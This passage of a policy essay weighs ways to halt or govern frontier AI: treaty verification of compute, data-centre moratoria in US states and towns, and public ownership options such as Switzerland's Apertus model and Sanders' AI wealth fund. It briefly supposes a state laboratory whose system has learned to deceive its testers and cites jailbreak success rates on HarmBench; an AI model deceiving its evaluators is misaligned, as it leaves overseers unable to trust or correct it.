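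It reaches no firm conclusion about a site with 1,000 H100s. If 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations, 1,000 working equally efficiently would need about 12 days. In a year they could perform 3 × 10^25, three times the Sanders bill's threshold. Inspectors would have to find such a site through sales records, informants or chance.

The inspection rules also contain a loophole. The Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies and satellites, but the veto would block the inspection that is supposed to settle such suspicions.

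*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, proposes building some of the controls into the chips. These would include a cap on operations and a licence without which a chip would not work. The paper concedes that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly the changes to hardware. The institute relies on an earlier estimate that ideal controls, able to withstand a government secretly trying to cheat, would take two to five years to develop.

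Progress in AI since 2025 has made verification harder. The draft lets people run existing models because, when the institute wrote it, running them did not seem to bring superintelligence much closer. The institute warned that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is near that point or has already passed it. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need inspectors who could tell whether a data centre was being used to answer customers' questions or to develop a better training method. The institute said that this kind of monitoring might become impossible.

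### What a halt would cost

ITIF also argues that stopping would deprive people of AI's benefits. It expects more capable AI to speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It calls the benefits "already tangible" and many of the most dire risks speculative. It wants safety research to continue alongside the development of better systems.

Campaigners reply that people would keep the AI they already have, and that PauseAI and the institute would permit narrow medical tools. This is only a partial answer. Some discoveries may need a general system that can read across several sciences, plan experiments and write its own software, and a halt would prevent companies from building better general systems. The draft's restrictions on chip research would slow narrow tools too.

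A delay also harms people who die waiting for a cure that better AI could have delivered sooner. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean roughly six million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. That would justify about 13 years of delay, and lowering the risk by five points would justify more than 60. Someone who put the entire risk at one in a thousand would accept little more than one year, even to eliminate it.

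Whether to stop depends mainly on how large the risk is and how much of it a halt would remove. The institute points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than its 10% figure for extinction. But engineers can draw on decades of experience with reactors, whereas estimates of the chance of extinction from AI come from personal judgement. And if a halt merely drove development into secret sites, people would still face the risk without getting the benefits.

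### Power for the enforcers

To enforce the draft, governments would need to know where every large cluster of AI chips was, read the code of medium-sized projects and track researchers' jobs. The institute admits that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave "perhaps 1-10 individuals" in control of the most powerful technology in the world. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of some nuclear research.

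That reply is convincing only if superintelligence is a real prospect; otherwise, the world would have accepted the surveillance for nothing. Attacking data centres in a country outside the agreement could also start a war, since that country would not have agreed to tolerate such an attack and might have nuclear weapons.

The draft does little to restrain its two leading members. The United States and China could together amend the agreement without the consent of France, India or any other member. The Executive Council would review whether each attack was necessary and proportionate, but a country that had carried one out could presumably veto a finding against itself. The institute keeps the Council small so that it can act quickly. Adding members would make it harder for two countries to abuse their power, but if each new member also had a veto, it would be harder to reach decisions.

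### The precedent of autonomous weapons

Vetoes have already held up the longest campaign for an AI treaty. It concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and took its case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

A review conference in 2021 failed to agree on steps towards new law. In a statement published by UNA-UK, the campaign blamed a minority of states that included the United States and Russia. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a legal instrument by 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the convention's members agreed only to keep talking for ten days a year. By August 2026,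 autonomous weapons were "already a reality", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute has also joined this campaign. Its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a September forum the institute co-sponsored in New York, where ministers and UN officials asked for negotiations to begin at the next review conference, in November.

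The UN arms conference stopped short of a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was closer to Tegmark's view. States have at least moved from discussing rules to drafting them, but this took 13 years,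 and any state can still block the result.

The weapons campaign's record is discouraging for anyone who wants a quick treaty on superintelligence. Its demand was narrower, and by its own count 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but armies deployed the weapons while talks continued.

But superintelligence differs from these weapons in ways that could make agreement easier. An army that uses an autonomous weapon gains a military advantage while much of the danger falls on other people, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. A large data centre is also easier to find than software that lets a drone choose its own targets. The institute's agreement could begin with only two countries, so Russia could not block it, although the United States could. The weapons convention has also worked before. In 1995 its members agreed to prohibit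 blinding laser weapons before they were widely used.

Campaigners can also go around a forum that requires consensus. In 1997 a group of countries agreed to ban landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Each country that gives up its mines makes some people safer, even if others keep theirs. But a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would achieve very little, because the leading developers would be outside it. Even a successful ban can lose members when they feel threatened. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that several European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

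## Limits on data centres

Campaigners who cannot get a treaty can still try to block the data centres where companies train their models. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, a grid connection, a cooling system and usually a permit. Data centres seldom need federal permits, as Hunter (2026) explains in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, so states, counties and towns make most of the decisions. A law Donald Trump signed on 3 December to speed up federal permitting leaves most of that power with state and local governments. A group with no influence in Washington may therefore be able to block a data centre by winning a vote at a county meeting.

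Data centres are also easy to see, and a resident can hear their gas turbines from her bedroom. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) describes them as the physical form of companies that many people distrust, so a meeting about water can turn to jobs and the power of large technology firms. Pi and colleagues found that challenges to AI depend partly on how tangible the harm is, and mention local activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri.

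### The Moratorium Act

Bernie Sanders took these local fights to the national level with a bill on 25 March 2026, six months before he introduced one to ban superintelligence. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, backed it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, counts a site as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define, or if it has a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

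Twenty megawatts is about the average electricity use of 16,000 American homes. If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 of them. Those chips could perform 10^25 operations in just over a week at the efficiency the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes. The size limit therefore covers sites that could easily train a model defined as advanced under Sanders' later bill.

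Building or upgrading an AI data centre could not "commence or proceed", so work would stop on unfinished sites and could not start on planned ones. Existing data centres could keep running. The definition includes the equipment inside a building, so a court might treat replacing old chips as an upgrade.

| Site | Would the Act stop it? |
|---|---|
| New 15-megawatt site for training frontier models | Yes, if this counts as "at scale" |
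| New 30-megawatt weather supercomputer with liquid cooling | Yes |
| New 60-megawatt video archive with air cooling and low-power racks | No |
| Half-built 500-megawatt AI site | Yes |
| Existing AI site replacing its chips with faster ones | Probably |
| Existing AI site training a new frontier model on the chips it has | No |

Building could resume only after Congress had passed laws on three subjects. The laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release. They would have to give workers a share of the gains from AI, through policies to prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth. They would have to stop new data centres from raising consumers' bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let the communities affected reject them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly.

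The conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the whole Act, so they work more as a public list of demands. The energy secretary could inspect sites and demand records, but the bill contains no fines or prison terms, unlike the superintelligence bill.

### What kind of rule is it?

The Act is poorly designed as an environmental rule. Its findings are mostly warnings about jobs, surveillance and extinction, and the only one about a particular data centre concerns the size and electricity use of Meta's site in Louisiana. An ordinary environmental law would let a company build once it had met the standard, but the Act would block even a solar-powered data centre that used no fresh water until Congress had dealt with unemployment.

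A limit on data centres restricts the supply of compute, which might slow the arrival of more capable systems. It is not a capability limit, because a company could still train any model it liked on the chips it already had.

The Act makes most sense as a bargaining tool. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing. The moratorium would stop them until Congress passed AI legislation, giving them a strong reason to support such legislation. But Sanders would first need a majority willing to halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide, and that majority could presumably pass a safety law directly. His best reply is that people can agree to stop something before they agree on what should replace it, as the opponents of pre-emption did. Once the moratorium was in force, though, those who liked it for its own sake could vote against the laws that would end it.

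None of this has been tested, because the bill has gained little support in Congress. Brookings attributes the lack of support partly to fears of falling behind China. Frank Pallone, the leading Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium too.

### Three hundred local pauses

Local governments have moved much faster. Hunter reports that by early November 2026, researchers linked to the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states. They counted 73 new ones in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) uses a survey that found 173 in June, so the monthly figures depend heavily on the source. The moratoria most commonly last a year, and local governments have extended at least 25 of them.

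Voters have mostly favoured stricter limits. On 3 November they approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would have encouraged them. Some of the approved measures set terms for building, such as one in Perry, Ohio, that requires developers to give financial guarantees in return for tax breaks.

New York has the best-known state pause. In June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on some permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, issued a narrower order. In her announcement, carried in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, she cited utility bills and natural resources. She promised to lift the pause once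 the state had finished an environmental study and set standards, which could take up to a year.

The order covers only certain state environmental permits for sites of at least 50 megawatts. In *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), DLA Piper advised developers to check whether the state had already judged their applications complete, which would exempt them, and whether they could seek local approvals in the meantime. The order also exempts Empire AI, the state's own research consortium. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that many upstate residents and environmental groups want Hochul to sign the legislature's stricter bill, which had not yet reached her in early December.

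Texas matters more to the industry, because it accounts for almost 30% of the capacity that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028. In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, ordered an audit of projects waiting to join the grid. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* that Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on 21 September, the latest of several moves against data centres before the November election. Public Citizen and the monitoring group FracTracker found that regulators still took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium, according to Baddour (2026) in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*.

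The regulators resumed reviewing permits in mid-November, two weeks after the election and about three weeks before the grid operator had planned to file its audit. Rains (2026) calls Abbott the outgoing governor in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned for a moratorium that would last until the legislature protected households from higher bills and gave communities a say, so developers may have little time to get permits before a moratorium.

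In Memphis, Tennessee, opposition to the data centre of Elon Musk's xAI began with residents who already faced an unusually high risk of cancer and feared that its gas turbines would make the air worse. A community group started measuring the pollution itself, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that the city now has a temporary pause and is working on permanent rules. But xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where Memphis has no authority.

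### How much building has stopped

Local moratoria have delayed very little data centre construction so far. SemiAnalysis reviewed each project and found that local pauses were likely to delay three of them. Those three account for 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in places with moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, a figure that excludes the Texas permit freeze. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the relevant approval until the pause had expired. Some towns with moratoria had no active proposals, including Edmond, Oklahoma, which extended its pause until June 2027.

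SemiAnalysis's pre-election report, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), put the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027 at 33.8 gigawatts, with about three-quarters already under construction. The country was due to add another 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and most of those projects had not broken ground. SemiAnalysis sells construction forecasts to the industry, so it has an interest in defending them, but its project-by-project count is still better evidence than the number of moratoria. On these figures, a campaign to affect the supply of compute has a better chance of changing the capacity added in 2028 than in 2027. *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* (Morales, 2026) likewise reports that the effects of the bans may take years to appear.

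Opposition can still hurt a particular developer. In New Mexico, local resistance, permit problems and power shortages delayed Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development. Davis and Olson report that Oracle took steps in response to protect itself from the cost of the delays.

### Bills and water

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills by pushing up the price of power where supply is short. It can also raise them if the utility builds lines and power stations for it and spreads the cost over all its customers. If a utility with a million customers spent $1 billion on equipment for a data centre that the developer then abandoned, each customer's share would be $1,000, before interest.

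Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found electricity prices had risen by up to 267% in some places between 2020 and 2025. Data centres were not the only cause, since power was unusually cheap during the pandemic. A large new customer can even lower other customers' bills if it pays for its own connection, because the utility can spread the cost of the existing grid over more sales.

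Electricity bills depend more on the terms on which companies build data centres than on whether they build them. New York is considering making developers pay in advance and contribute to an insurance pool, which would directly address the problem of abandoned projects. A pause gives officials time to write such rules, but if they don't write them, it only postpones the higher bills.

Some data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, while others recirculate liquid in a closed loop, which can use much less water. Sanders' bill treats liquid cooling as a sign of AI, so it could block a data centre designed to use less water. Brookings says estimates of the environmental effects vary widely because companies keep the data private. The bill's quarterly reports on each site's water, energy and emissions would make more of this data available, and Congress could require them without a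 moratorium.

### Bargaining over AI law

Local opponents have won concessions. Amazon and Google have started to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept their plans secret, and some developers now offer credits towards household electricity bills, as Barkin and colleagues describe. Developers often find they can meet such conditions and carry on, despite the expense.

This is good for residents but does little for people who fear superintelligence. A county can demand quieter fans but usually has no expertise in AI safety and no power over what a company trains. Once the neighbours are satisfied, the company can build its data centre. Hochul's conditions for lifting the New York pause do not cover model testing or capabilities. Only a legislature that can also regulate AI could trade permits for safety rules, as Sanders proposes.

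### Slower frontier progress

Limiting the total supply of chips has two advantages over limiting training runs. Inspectors would not need to know what a data centre was doing, because a shortage of chips would constrain research as well as training. A supply limit would also prevent companies from stockpiling chips during a pause on training and then making a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

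But companies could still make a lot of progress with their existing data centres. They could move chips from serving customers to research, at the cost of some revenue, or install newer chips that do more work with the same electricity, unless the law forbade upgrades. They could also find better training methods. If methods kept improving sixfold a year and companies would otherwise have doubled their chips annually, freezing the number of chips would cut annual growth in effective training compute from twelvefold to sixfold. After three years, companies would have an eighth of the effective compute they would have had without the freeze, but still more than 200 times what they started with. The freeze might reduce growth further if it also slowed research into better methods.

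A freeze would have less effect if chips were already the scarcer resource. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) suggests that the industry's shortage could move from buildings to chips. A company might then lose nothing from a delayed building, because it would have had no chips to install there.

Companies could also build abroad. A town cannot prevent this, but Sanders' bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires. The United States does not have those laws itself, and few countries, if any, seem to meet all the conditions, so at first the ban would cover nearly the whole world. Foreign companies that depend on American chips would have to slow down too, but Chinese companies could keep building with Chinese chips. Critics raise much the same objection to an American ban on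 superintelligence.

### What it would cost

New York's statewide moratorium on data centres halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Business groups in New York said the moratorium could hurt the state. Trump wrote in August that communities opposing data centres would end up "backwards and poor".

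Hochul can reply that the state has delayed rather than cancelled the investment. If investors need an 8% annual return, a one-year delay to $10 billion of projects costs them about $800 million. Much of the money would also go on chips and other equipment from outside the area. Data centres create relatively few permanent jobs and often receive generous tax breaks, so a town may gain less than the size of the investment suggests.

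These replies are much weaker for a national moratorium with no end date. Such a moratorium could halt about 25 gigawatts of capacity already under construction in the 20 largest states if it took effect before the 2027 projects were finished, and builders would lose work immediately. Davis and Olson report that developers have signed $1 trillion in leases to support the expansion. Brookings warns that broad bans could cause some firms massive financial problems, and prefers disclosure, protection for electricity customers and agreements with local communities. Someone who thinks frontier AI may kill everyone would accept these losses, but would also want better evidence that a building freeze reduces the danger.

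### Why Sanders and Bannon agree

Sanders and Steve Bannon both see data centres as burdening ordinary people to serve the ambitions of technology billionaires. They also share some of the worries of groups that warn AI could cause human extinction, and Bannon signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. They can oppose data centres together without agreeing on what government should do about AI afterwards. Sanders wants federal approval of AI products, union labour and shared wealth, which few of Bannon's followers would vote for.

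The conservatives of Humans First and Sanders come closest to agreeing on local consent. Humans First opposes a national ban on data centres, so it could not support Sanders' moratorium as written, but it wants communities to have a veto, which is one of his conditions for ending the moratorium. Politicians in both parties have noticed that limits on data centres are popular. In the ten governors' races that Barkin and colleagues examined, nine of the twenty nominees, split about evenly between the parties, wanted a pause on new construction.

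PauseAI has reasons to keep its distance from the local groups, even though they are blocking projects it might also want blocked. Its own proposal would let companies keep running existing models and building narrow medical tools, both of which need data centres. A resident who objects to noise may be content if the developer moves the site 50 miles away, but the move would not address PauseAI's concerns. And if PauseAI repeated a claim about water that turned out to be exaggerated, people might be less likely to believe its warnings about extinction.

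## Public control: ownership, public provision and democratic decision

A town can block a data centre, but it cannot tell the company what to build elsewhere. Supporters of public control want the public to have a say in that too. They use "public control" to mean at least five arrangements, and someone who supports one may have good reason to oppose another.

A public option is an AI model or computing service that a government pays for and opens to everyone, alongside those sold by private companies. A public stake gives the public part of the shares or profits of private AI companies. Under utility-style regulation, companies stay in private hands but a regulator controls their prices and whom they must serve. Under nationalisation, the state owns the laboratory. A citizens' assembly is a random sample of the public that makes or recommends decisions about AI.

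| Arrangement | Who owns the AI? | Who decides? | Who gains? | What happens to dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public option | A public body, or nobody if anyone may copy it | Officials or researchers | Users, small firms, public services | Private companies carry on as before |
| Public stake | Investors and a public fund | Managers, and the fund if its shares carry votes | Investors and the public | The fund could vote for caution, but might lose money by it |
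| Utility-style regulation | Investors | Managers, within the regulator's rules | Customers | Usually not the regulator's job |
| Nationalisation | The state | The government | Whoever the government chooses | The government can stop the work or speed it up |
| Citizens' assembly | No change | Ordinary people, if the government obeys them | Depends on the decision | Members could ask for a ban, or decline to |

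### The argument from private power

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes publicly funded AI, makes a full case for taking power away from private companies. It first claims that a few firms control AI because computing, data and specialised staff are expensive, and because the firms with the most users get the most feedback for improving their products. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, adds that when a handful of firms define how AI works, the systems increasingly reflect those firms' values and economic interests. This is largely true of frontier models. But Meta and Alibaba let anyone download some of their models, so a business that can't train its own still has some choice of supplier.

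The Network also argues that people will come to depend on AI as they depend on roads and electricity, and that suppliers will raise prices and cut corners once customers are unable to leave. It points to social media, search engines and app stores as examples. The comparison is stronger where switching is harder. A firm that uses AI to draft letters can change supplier in an afternoon, while a hospital that has rebuilt its records around one company's model might need years.

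Many campaigners would ask only for regulation. The Network thinks regulation is too slow, and notes that companies sometimes withdraw from a regulated market rather than comply, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept one of its models out of the European Union. Its most distinctive argument is that regulation lets a society slow or stop AI development but not choose its direction. For example, a regulator can forbid a company to sell an emotion detector, but it will have trouble making one build a good translator for Romansh, a Swiss language with only tens of thousands of speakers.

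The argument's weakest premise is its last, that public bodies would do better. The public cannot run a laboratory itself, so a minister, a commission or a group of professors has to do it, and any of them can serve the public badly. The case against private power also does not favour any one of the five arrangements. Utility regulation might satisfy someone worried about prices, and a public stake might satisfy someone worried about inequality. Someone worried about extinction might find neither useful, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if it were publicly owned.

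### Public models and public computers

Switzerland's Apertus shows that a government can train a large language model for a modest sum. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the threshold in Bernie Sanders' superintelligence bill. The main run used about six million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $12 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

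The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model, started in December 2023 with more than ten million chip-hours and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs. The grant covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, so it costs about 55 centimes a year per Swiss resident.

The developers published the model, its code and the method for assembling its training data under terms that let anyone copy, change or sell them. They excluded documents from the training data if the owners had told AI companies not to crawl them, even if the documents were collected before the owners objected.

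A year after Apertus launched, people had downloaded it more than four million times, and its team knew of at least 70 outside deployments, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of official documents to Apertus. Its migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages, can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a Basel news site, uses the model to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament, according to the national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026). Public AI offers a free chat service for people who cannot run the model themselves (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

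But in its developers' own tests, Apertus does much worse at programming, mathematics and reasoning than other downloadable models of its size. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that likes Apertus and uses it often, told Swissinfo that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Some of the gap exists because its developers refuse to train on data that other developers take. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering residents' questions, had not yet used it for a client.

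Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, replies that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That answer is good enough for Ticino's translators, but it means giving up one of the Public AI Network's main hopes, that a good public option will force private firms to behave better. Customers who need the best model available can't put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to switch to one that is two years older.

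Competing with OpenAI would cost far more than building a public model like Apertus. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, puts New York's Empire AI at $400 million, Britain's AI Research Resource at £300 million and the European Union's supercomputing programme at €7 billion over seven years. Project Jupiter, a single private development in New Mexico, is priced at $165 billion. The best reply to the objection about cost is that most public services do not need a frontier model. That reply supports modest spending on models like Apertus, but not the amount needed to compete with OpenAI.

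Public ownership has not made Apertus unusually safe either. On HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, well-known ways of getting round a model's refusals worked on the 70-billion-parameter version about 36% of the time, compared with 42% for a Meta model of the same size and 10% for one of Alibaba's. The developers also tested by hand whether the model would help with dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, and found nothing they thought justified delaying its release. They were probably right, given how weak the model is, but they were judging their own model, as OpenAI was when it decided that GPT-4.1 needed no model card.

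A training limit strict enough to stop superintelligence could also stop a public model that hardly anyone fears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and training Apertus, a Swiss public model, took almost seven times that. In July 2026 its developers released an update, Apertus 1.5, after training the larger version on two trillion more tokens. By the usual formula, this extra training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, eight times what the draft allows for further training of an existing model. Under the treaty, the developers would have had to ask its technical body for an exemption both times.

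California plans to build a public computing cluster but has apparently not funded it. A law of September 2025 provides for CalCompute, a publicly owned cluster for researchers and small companies, to be established within the University of California if possible. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an unpaid group of 14 would plan the cluster. A state official would appoint eight members, the speaker of the Assembly three from labour organisations, and a Senate committee three from groups such as consumer advocates. The group would have to recommend who could use the cluster, so it could turn dangerous projects away.

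CalCompute's planners must report by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. California Compute's *Primary Documents*, a page from spring 2026, lists no such funding. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists five items for the agency that would house the planners, none of them for CalCompute. The $351.7 billion budget that Governor Gavin Newsom then signed mostly continued existing technology projects, StateScoop reported. If the legislature has not funded CalCompute, the January deadline has no legal force.

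### Half of every AI company

On 18 June 2026, between his data centre moratorium and his ban on superintelligence, Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would have to transfer 50% of their shares to a national fund as a one-time tax. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Each year it would pay out 5% of its value, or $350 billion on that estimate, for cheques and for services such as health care and housing. If all of that went on cheques, each American would receive a little over $1,000 a year.

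The bill also aims at public control, and Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and no party could hold more than four seats. According to Sanders' summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one seat would represent expertise in AI safety, and the others would include seats for labour, privacy, public safety and the management of large funds.

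Companies would have to hand over shares in exact proportion to those outstanding, so a founder could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that companies would have to do this regardless of their own rules on issuing shares. Half the votes are usually enough to block a shareholders' resolution but not to pass one, so the commissioners would need the support of at least one other shareholder to change a company's direction.

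The fund's commissioners might not want to slow AI development, because the annual payment depends on share prices. If they voted to halt frontier development at every company and share prices fell by 40%, a $1,000 payment would become $600, and voters would notice. The commissioners would have a duty to promote both public safety and financial solvency. Sanders' other bill, a ban on superintelligence, could also lower share prices and so reduce the fund's payments.

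Paying people could also weaken the fund's control. A company that spends everything it earns on chips pays no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

Sanders compares his fund to those of Norway and Alaska, but his would work differently. Norway's fund spreads its money over thousands of foreign companies and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. Sanders' fund would hold half of each large company in one American industry. He says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, "not the federal government". Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the public, as half owner, would bear half of any loss.

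Critics quoted by The Center Square, a news service, said the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill addresses part of this concern. A company that moved its headquarters overseas would still owe the tax if people in the United States continued to manage it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. It would be harder to stop investors from choosing a foreign company in the first place. The $200 million sales threshold creates another problem, since a firm with sales of $199 million would owe nothing but could lose half its shares if one more customer took it past the threshold.

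The idea of a public stake in AI has more support than Sanders's bill. The bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and had no official cosponsors, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund", and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Donald Trump has also said the government should own part of the AI companies. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a wealth fund, while his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the shares to go into Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

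None of these people needs to agree with Sanders about control. When the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no seat on the board and promised to vote with management on most matters. A similar stake in an AI laboratory could make the public richer without giving it any say over what the laboratory builds. It would also give the government a financial interest in the laboratory's growth.

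### Treating AI companies as utilities

Governments can control a company's behaviour without owning any of it. For much of the twentieth century, American regulators let AT&T keep a near-monopoly on telephone service and in return controlled its prices. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whose work the Public AI Network cites, have argued for applying the law of networks and utilities to AI. This might require a cloud company to rent chips to its rivals on the same terms it gives its own AI division, or to sell that division. When the Network writes about AI utilities, it means public ones, which are a kind of public option.

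These rules would help a start-up whose only supplier of computing was also its main competitor. They do much less about dangerous capabilities, and could increase the danger. Regulators often let a utility earn a fixed return on what it invests. If a company could borrow at 7% and was allowed to earn 9%, every extra $100 billion of data centres would earn its shareholders $2 billion a year after interest. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this encourages a utility to build too much.

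A duty to serve everyone can also conflict with safety. A developer might want to limit sales of a model that is good at hacking to security firms it has checked, and an equal-access rule would forbid that unless lawmakers wrote an exception. Even with the exception, a utility regulator mostly checks whether the service is fair and reliable. An authority would need a licensing system, or the federal charter in Sanders' superintelligence bill, to decide that nobody should build the product.

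### A state-run laboratory

Some supporters of state control over frontier AI want to speed up its development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence. He thought a start-up could not keep its secrets from Chinese spies or be trusted with such a weapon. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. The programme would have paid private companies to do much of the work rather than nationalising them.

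The United States nationalised nuclear technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and a civilian commission ran them. Someone who thinks superintelligence is at least as dangerous might reasonably question whether shareholders should own it.

State ownership has advantages for people who want to stop AI development. A government that owned every leading laboratory would end the race between domestic companies that researchers such as Jacob Coxon complain about. It could halt a project with an order, without waiting for Congress to define superintelligence or for a court to interpret the definition. It could also open its laboratories to foreign inspectors as part of a treaty.

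But suppose the government owns the leading laboratory and a rival state is six months behind. The laboratory's safety staff report that the newest system has learned to deceive its testers, and they ask for a halt of at least six months. The president's military advisers say this would erase the country's lead.

At a private laboratory, an outside regulator might step in, or an alarmed employee could resign and tell the public, as Coxon did. At a state laboratory, the regulator may work for the same president who wants to win. An employee with a security clearance could go to prison for talking to a reporter, and outside testers would see only what the government chose to show them. Merging the companies could also speed up the work, because three laboratories that could each manage a training run of 10^26 operations might together manage one of 3 × 10^26.

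The game theory of Roussel and colleagues suggests that public ownership could also make a pause between states harder to keep. Their players are already states, so public ownership does not by itself give either a reason to pause. Two equal states can sustain a mutual pause when the cost of a catastrophe (C) is above a threshold, which rises from about 0.3 to about 1.6 as the winner's advantage (W) goes from 0.5 to 1. If bringing a laboratory into the state led officials to think of AI more as a weapon than as a product, they might come to see W as higher, which would raise the threshold.

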